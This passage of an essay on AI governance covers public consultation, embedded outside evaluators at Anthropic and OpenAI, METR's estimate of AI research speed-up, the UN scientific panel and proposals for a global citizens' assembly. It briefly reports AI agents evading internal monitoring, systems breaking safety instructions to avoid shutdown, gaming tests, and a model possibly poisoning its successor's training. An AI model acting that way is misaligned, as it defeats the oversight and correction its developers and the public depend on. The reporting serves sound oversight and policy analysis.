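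The case against letting such exercises settle whether to release a model is stronger. The relevant test results are often secret. A thousand Americans, or the customers of one company, have no mandate to accept a danger on behalf of everyone else. If they voted for a pause, a competitor could carry on. These are good reasons to give the decision to a public authority that can see the evidence and bind every company, but not to leave it with the company that expects to profit from the release.

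Critics of participation in AI use the term "participation washing". *RelAItionship Building* (2025) applies it to methods that "manufacture consent for decisions made undemocratically". *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most participatory AI research informs or consults people without sharing control with them.

The charge is unfair to the 2023 constitution experiment, because Huang and colleagues published the votes and the code, and listed where their own judgement had affected the outcome. The charge is fairer when a company makes large claims for a small exercise. OpenAI says it is investing in methods like its survey to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but the survey had 1,000 participants and the company's staff can reject their recommendations.

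Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* that better consultation by companies would not be enough. He accepts that Anthropic wrote its constitution thoughtfully, but argues that only democratic authorisation can make such principles legitimate, and that the authority to govern AI belongs with public institutions. This is close to Estlund's objection that being correct does not make someone the boss. Abiri's argument is most convincing for rules about weapons or human control of AI, which affect people who never chose the product. A legislature need not decide how friendly a chatbot should be, since a user who dislikes its manner can choose another.

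Other critics think companies consult the public about too small a part of a model's life. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes collective control over all of development and deployment, not just the final adjustments to a model's behaviour. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) compares the usual consultations to an election after which voters can never remove the winner, and argues that the public must be able to raise problems together after a release and withdraw its consent. *Living constitutions* (2026) similarly argues for regular revision. It would let many people contribute observations about a model, but would have a deliberative body with real delegated authority resolve conflicts and write the text. None of the three companies has such a body.

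### What participants could influence

Participants in the 2023 experiment had the most control over the question, one of the five tests of influence, because they could write their own statements. But they could not usefully propose that Anthropic stop building larger models, since the organisers wanted only principles for a chatbot. OpenAI chose its prompts in advance. Landemore's planned worldwide consultation through AI platforms would cover broader questions, including what AI should never be allowed to do.

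None of the companies based these exercises on its unpublished safety tests, some of which outside evaluators now see. Participants could comment before a chatbot's rules were next revised, but not before a release.

OpenAI responded best to its participants, publishing which kinds of change it had adopted or rejected and why. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, which presented the 2024 results, included promises to disclose more about how Meta uses the results and to report back to participants. These promises were voluntary, and participants could not enforce them.

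Participants also had no power to block a company's decisions. Users who dislike a decision can cancel their accounts, as British consumers could stop buying beef in 1990. But cancelling would not protect them from a pathogen that someone else had made with the model's help.

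## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The members of the public who advised AI companies on chatbots never saw the companies' unpublished safety tests. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside professional evaluators, some of whom work in the companies' offices, see more of this evidence than before.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI models to improve more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same pledge about evaluators, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. By then, the July break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the field, and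 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

The two promises are connected because a company that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals have done the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted evaluators to report incidents, examine how companies train their models and verify that companies keep their safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

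### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's earlier terms. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. OpenAI offered to pay them, though some declined, and payment didn't depend on the results. OpenAI treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, so an evaluator who saw alarming behavior needed the company's permission to tell anyone.

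Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems work against their developers, points out that a model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by poisoning its successor's training. Some risks also depend on things that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. Apollo thinks tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain work and influence from this conclusion, but the incident is good evidence for it.

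In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine this information and tell the public what they concluded. This would help the citizen in Anderson's method, who cannot judge a company's reasons for secrecy from outside.

### The terms

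Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

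OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
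| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and possibly its monitoring systems | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | The same, and OpenAI must confirm anything learned only from its employees |
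| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | The same, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | The same, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and decides any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce will report publicly which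 requests OpenAI refused.

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which employees discuss their work. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

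In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should welcome the programme and still say that it breaks the promise. That seems right. The terms are better than those of 2025 because OpenAI can no longer hide that it has withheld something. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. But if OpenAI refuses routinely, readers will learn very little from each refusal.

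Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion on whether the models are safe.

### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

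METR has published the most informative review so far of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because AI that builds better AI could make progress too fast for safety work or governments to keep up.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that the model could not automate research in key fields.

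The second review was much larger. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. That is about half a year of one person's work, at a company with thousands of employees. METR took no money, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

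METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
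| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. The summary of a story by AP (2026) stated without caveats that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. As with the Southwood report on BSE, the estimate was reported more widely than its caveats, though this estimate was a warning rather than a reassurance.

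### What METR corrected

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

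The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is plausibly the cause. The public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" may have been true of the central estimate, but it left out the fact that mattered most for the decision, which was that Anthropic's own staff considered it plausible that they were above the threshold. A reader would have thought that the company was safely below it.

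In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic's position changed that month. The week METR published its review, the company said in documents for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended filing on 10 November said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have hastened this change, since Anthropic had checked the text for confidential material before publication and must have known what the review would say. But lawyers for a company selling shares also want it to disclose risks, and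 Anthropic's own estimate was already close to two.

METR has had a clearer effect at OpenAI. In October it reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that an AI agent could avoid the company's monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

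### What readers had to take on trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the risk. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because information that speeds up AI research would be dangerous in the hands of a careless rival. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason and make the same redactions.

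METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence, and METR listed the kinds it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. So readers know that METR made difficult judgements but cannot check whether they would have made the same ones. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the project and wrote her own analysis from the public version.

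Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

Outsiders could still argue with the parts that METR published. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

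progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its computing power to match, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46%, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46, so AI's direct contribution is a little under half of the increase. One could also credit AI with the contribution of the extra computers, on the grounds that the company bought them because AI had made them more useful. The choice matters because Anthropic's threshold depends on whether AI, rather than extra computing power, explains the acceleration. The figures that might help settle the question are probably among those Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors.

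Before METR's assessment was published, Cotra worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too soon. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good results on a test may show only that training taught the model to pass it. When the methods are this immature, an evaluator's conclusion is partly a personal judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to improve on that judgement.

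### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges argues that METR is no check on Anthropic. METR, which has about 35 employees, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit a company's books. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits to having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR.

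The free use of models is the weakest of these points, because an evaluator needs to run the models to evaluate them. The ties deserve more weight, though they have not stopped METR from publicly contradicting Anthropic twice in 2026. METR pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted a survey, which a reviewer who wanted only to please the company would not have done. Goldman's treatment of biased experts also suggests giving extra weight to criticism from someone inclined to be friendly. But METR agreed in both reviews that the danger was low, so neither shows what it would do if it thought a valuable new model was too dangerous to keep training and the company disagreed.

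Gyges is most convincing about power. Bank supervisors work for the government and can call on its authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that loses its access also loses much of its ability to work, and evaluators can notice this without any company threatening them.

The evaluators also judge the companies by rules the companies wrote. METR can assess whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, but Anthropic set that threshold and decided what should happen after crossing it. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators who are engaged by a company and apply its own limits cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly to witness the evaluations.

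Making evaluators more independent would not give them the authority to decide how much risk to accept. In an interview in October, Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having more control over how they use it. Six excellent researchers with access to everything at OpenAI could estimate the number and severity of those harms, but nobody chose them to represent the people who would suffer.

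### The accord, the Standards Authority and the Illinois audits

On 29 September AI executives met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Austin describes it as "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. The accord also allows the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, which they had feared antitrust law might forbid.

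The government was unlikely to hold the companies to these promises. Weeks earlier, Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against them if they tried to slow down. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the signatories, and an official at the agency told a newspaper that America needed to win the race "absolutely". Austin infers that the administration can approve cooperation it likes and punish cooperation that slows development. An evaluator who concluded that a company should pause would therefore have no obvious ally in the federal government.

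OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they will fund. It will coordinate pre-release model testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

Austin disputes the comparison because FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions, and federal law requires most brokerages to join. If FINRA became too lenient with its members, the commission could act against them itself. No such agency backs the new authority, and Austin thinks a divided Congress is unlikely to provide one. The authority could still do some good, since companies that share incident reports may learn from each other's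 mistakes sooner, and a later law could give its standards legal force. But tests just before release have the weakness that Apollo identified, and a body that depends on three companies for its money would find it hard to discipline any of them.

Illinois legislation signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. A legal duty removes the most serious weakness of the voluntary agreements, which is that a company can withdraw when it dislikes what an auditor does. Cotra's problem remains, because auditors need a standard to check a company against and there is not yet a good scientific basis for one.

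The Illinois audits also do not start until 2028. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the earlier rate, then between December 2026 and the start of 2028 it will make progress that would earlier have taken more than two years. METR's evaluators, by contrast, were at work within weeks. Speed is the best argument for voluntary review, provided that legislators do not take it as a reason to rely on voluntary review alone.

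There is little sign yet that embedded assessments will crowd out public oversight. NPR reports that METR's November assessment raised concern about AI that improves itself and led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But that assessment was close to a warning, and a favourable report could affect legislators quite differently. Transluce has said in advance that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

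### Assurances and staff concerns

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and neither tells the public that it is safe. Their assurances are about how they manage the risks. In its August report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its current models as low. OpenAI says that it slows down when it needs to, and that its evaluators will give people a clearer view of how companies handle the risks.

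Some employees have been less confident. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow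 its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Axios's sources do not specify how many people they mean by "many", and people who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. The report also does not contradict METR's finding of low risk, which concerned the models of July. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models to be low-risk. A favourable assessment of one model is weak evidence about the next, and at the pace METR measured, it goes out of date quickly.

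The staff were worried about internal models, where the public can expect the least from evaluators. Transluce may study an internal model but may not publish what it finds. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal models. Employees who want to raise a concern with Apollo need OpenAI's approval or involvement, which would discourage anyone afraid of being identified. The public learned of the doubts from a news outlet, just as Cambridge residents learned of Harvard's laboratory in 1976.

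*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the public's role. Amodei wrote in September that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". Asked on television that month about giving up control to governments, he favoured joint oversight by several democracies but said it would be "the work of years". Lovely replies that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology at all, and notes that Amodei expects extremely powerful AI as soon as 2027. Amodei's fear that a single government might abuse such power is reasonable, but it does not explain why a company should hold that power in the meantime.

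### What evaluators and the public can influence

Of the five tests of influence, evaluators do best on access to information. They have read private risk reports and studied models in training, which no citizens' assembly or public commenter has done. They have less control over which questions they examine. OpenAI agrees on a scope with each evaluator, although METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

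Outside evaluators' timing has been poor but should improve. METR's November review covered an August report on models from July. An evaluator who watches a model during training could raise a problem before the company decides to release the model, or even to use it internally.

The published terms do not require the companies to respond publicly to findings. OpenAI did so in 2025, when outsiders reviewed its safety tests for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Making this a standard condition would take the companies little effort and would let readers see whether a criticism had changed anything.

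Evaluators cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. At most, they can publish a damaging report after the company has checked it for confidential information. The public can read the published version and press legislators to act, but has no part in choosing the evaluators, setting the scope or deciding what to redact. Until the Illinois audits begin, no American law requires either company to let in an independent auditor.

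## The United Nations talks and the proposal for a global citizens' assembly

Outside evaluators examine Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, on terms the companies accepted. People in other countries share the risk but cannot vote for the American politicians who might regulate those companies. Almost every government belongs to the United Nations, which held its first regular talks on governing AI in July 2026. Campaigners want the talks to include ordinary residents, and Hélène Landemore wants a global citizens' assembly.

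### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. It set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews the evidence on AI's benefits and dangers, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to manage those benefits and dangers. Both cover only civilian AI.

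The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. No country or employer may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest but did not have to be free of them. Some members come from companies and governments, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

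The United States objected to the panel when the General Assembly appointed it in February 2026. The Inquirer quotes an American representative as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. But it would be hard to cede any authority to the panel, because it can only summarise research and the resolution forbids it to tell governments what to do.

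The panel published its first findings on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and producing misleading results.

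The panel was just as critical of how companies establish that their models are safe. Companies largely design the tests of their own models, define their own risk thresholds and choose most of the test data that government experts see. The panel concluded that assurance of AI safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill, whereas medicines and aircraft go through rigorous independent assessment. It judged that even developers of closed models, who have the most power to prevent misuse, cannot yet prevent it well enough, and that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to stop it.

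Anderson advises citizens to look for consensus in reports by leading scientific bodies. The UN panel's report is about as close as the AI field has come to such a consensus on the weakness of current safeguards. The panel's members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and they describe the report as their broad consensus. It is not entirely independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, because Yoshua Bengio leads that review and also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Both groups also summarise existing research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams that had done separate experiments. The panel's consensus does not extend to how likely a catastrophe is.

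The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to act, but that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. British ministers faced this dilemma over BSE in 1989. More research would not resolve the dilemma, because someone must still decide how much evidence of danger justifies a precaution. The panel's mandate leaves that decision to governments.

### Who could speak in Geneva

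The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the co-chairs' early figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. On either count, the attendees included many governments that have no part in the talks among the leading AI powers.

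Every government had an equal seat, and ministers had a separate session. Companies, academics, charities and technical bodies could join the plenary and the thematic discussions, but not all attendees got to speak. The organisers had held six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries build and use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

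The governments' ranking doesn't mean they think AI is safe. A country with no AI industry can do little about a model in California, but it can ask for training and computing power. Still, the ranking affects what governments discuss when they meet. The themes CADE picks out from the official summary include AI divides, infrastructure, human rights, child protection and international cooperation, but not loss of control, although Guterres named safety and red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD.

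Five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the Dialogue but found that it had too few women and Indigenous people and too little direct exchange between governments and everyone else. For the next meeting, they asked for help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries; confirmation for everyone on the list of speakers; at least two weeks' notice of panel changes; and a way for people who cannot attend or don't get to speak to contribute. They also asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on several uses of AI, including systems that meaningfully increase the threat from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

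The Dialogue formally produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but took no binding decisions. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs will hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. They must take other groups' contributions into account but do not have to explain how.

### The campaign for a citizens' track

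Civil society groups have their own policies, and none can claim to speak for residents in general. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants the UN process to include deliberation by ordinary people. It began in March 2026 with a meeting of just over 50 people, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Its supporters now include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

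A "track" is a regular route by which the results of public discussions reach official negotiators. According to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), the proposed track is modelled on the citizens' track at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. Local groups would hold community assemblies on AI, and a global deliberation would draw on them. The campaign's white paper (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*) calls for infrastructure to connect the two levels and for shared, high-quality evidence for participants. In September the campaign ran workshops to design a toolkit for local organisers.

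Community assemblies could reach people who would never answer a letter from a university. But if each group recruits its own members and picks its own speakers, nobody will be able to combine the results or say whom they represent. The campaign also wants access to a meeting that has no power over frontier models. The campaign's best opportunity is probably in 2027, because governments will be negotiating a text and Switzerland will host a separate AI summit in Geneva. *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a July workshop on linking the track to both the negotiations and the summit.

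### Public consent as a condition

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give the public far more power than a citizens' track would. Its signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. The ban would remain until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

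The first condition is mainly about facts and the second about values. Neither scientists nor voters could lift the ban alone, even if scientists thought the danger was small or the public badly wanted the benefits.

However, the two conditions are not fully independent. If scientists announced a consensus that superintelligence was safe, public support would rise because people defer to scientists, and the second condition might then add no scrutiny. Asking people how much risk they would accept would help prevent this if it were done before scientists announced how much risk remained.

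The statement also leaves open whose support would count and how to measure it. In the American polls of autumn 2026, support for a halt depended heavily on the question asked, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. The UN panel could plausibly report on scientific consensus, but no comparable body exists to report on public support.

### Landemore's three stages

Landemore published a plan for creating a global citizens' assembly in August 2026. She would have preferred a worldwide series of in-person meetings, which she, Sorota and Tang had proposed in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023), but she fears there may not be enough time. She therefore suggests starting with the fastest method and improving on it.

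| Stage | Who takes part | What they do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Users of the big AI platforms, perhaps hundreds of millions | Tell an AI model what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it | A draft within months |
| Online deliberation | People from many countries | Discuss the draft with each other live, with AI facilitators | Longer |
| Assemblies | Residents in local and national assemblies, then a global one | Ratify, change or replace the draft, with referendums where possible | Several years |

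The result would be a "global constitution" for AI. No court could enforce it, but Landemore hopes it would gain force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners would cite it. The plan would produce something useful even if time ran out after the first stage.

That first stage has serious problems, several of which Landemore acknowledges. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. According to the ITU, 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world, are not online. The models that summarise the answers are also biased. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, for example by being more secular. She suggests having several models debate the draft, to record their disagreements, and reporting the results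 by region, so that an average does not hide real differences.

Landemore also points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions instead of throwing them out. This is a poor comparison for a technology that moves so fast. American women did not have a guaranteed right to vote until more than 130 years after the Constitution took effect. If AI develops as quickly as she fears, the people left out of the first draft may get no chance to correct it.

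### The stag hunt

In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang turned from what AI is for to how fast companies should develop it. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the American and Chinese governments. Companies can use the race between governments to excuse their own by saying that if America slows down, China wins.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people regard them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if all of them keep to their posts. Any of them can instead chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make advanced systems safe, and the hare is the lead that one side can gain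 by racing on alone.

The numbers in this table are invented. The first number in each cell is the value to A and the second is the value to B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both sides slow down, neither gains by switching to racing, because racing alone would cut its payoff from 4 to 3. A joint slowdown is therefore stable. A joint race is also stable, since a side that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 0. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would race even if it were certain that the other would not.

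The table also shows how much trust a slowdown needs. Let p be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. On average, slowing down is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. The requirement is much stricter with more companies. If there are six and a single racer ruins the slowdown for the rest, each must be more than two-thirds sure that all five others will slow down. That takes about 92% confidence in each of them, assuming they decide independently.

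### What verification and an assembly would add

A promise does little to create this confidence. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who intends to race still gains if the other slows down (in the table, A gets 3 instead of 2). A company would therefore promise to slow down whether or not it intended to. This applies to the statements that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made in September, and to Elon Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right".

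Evidence from an outsider can be more persuasive. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is slowing down, which is too low for A to do the same. An outside evaluator working inside B then reports a slowdown. If the evaluator had a 90% chance of reporting this when B is slowing down and a 30% chance when it is not, A's estimate should rise to 75%, and A should slow down too. But if A thinks B controls the evaluator and would get a good report either way, the estimate stays at 50% and A keeps racing. Landemore and Tang are therefore right that an assurance needs a source that both sides trust.

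It also needs a measurement precise enough to distinguish a slowdown from a race. METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its speed, but the range of uncertainty ran from 1.3 to three times. A company could break a promise to hold its speed steady and stay within that range. Limits on something easier to check, such as the computing power used for one training run, might miss progress from better methods.

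Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of both AI companies and governments, to act as the credible witness. Such an assembly might not help establish the facts. Its members could not inspect a training run themselves, so a Chinese official who distrusted METR would have little reason to trust an assembly that relied on METR. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched a Soviet missile plant and Soviet inspectors watched an American one, so each side could trust its own people and did not need a neutral witness.

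An assembly can help more with the terms of a slowdown. Two rivals may both want to slow down but disagree about how fast is too fast, and each will suspect that a rule written by the other favours the other. A proposal from people who work for neither could offer a compromise both could accept. An assembly might also make breaking an agreement more embarrassing, particularly for an elected government whose own residents helped to write the agreement.

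### Whether the race is a stag hunt

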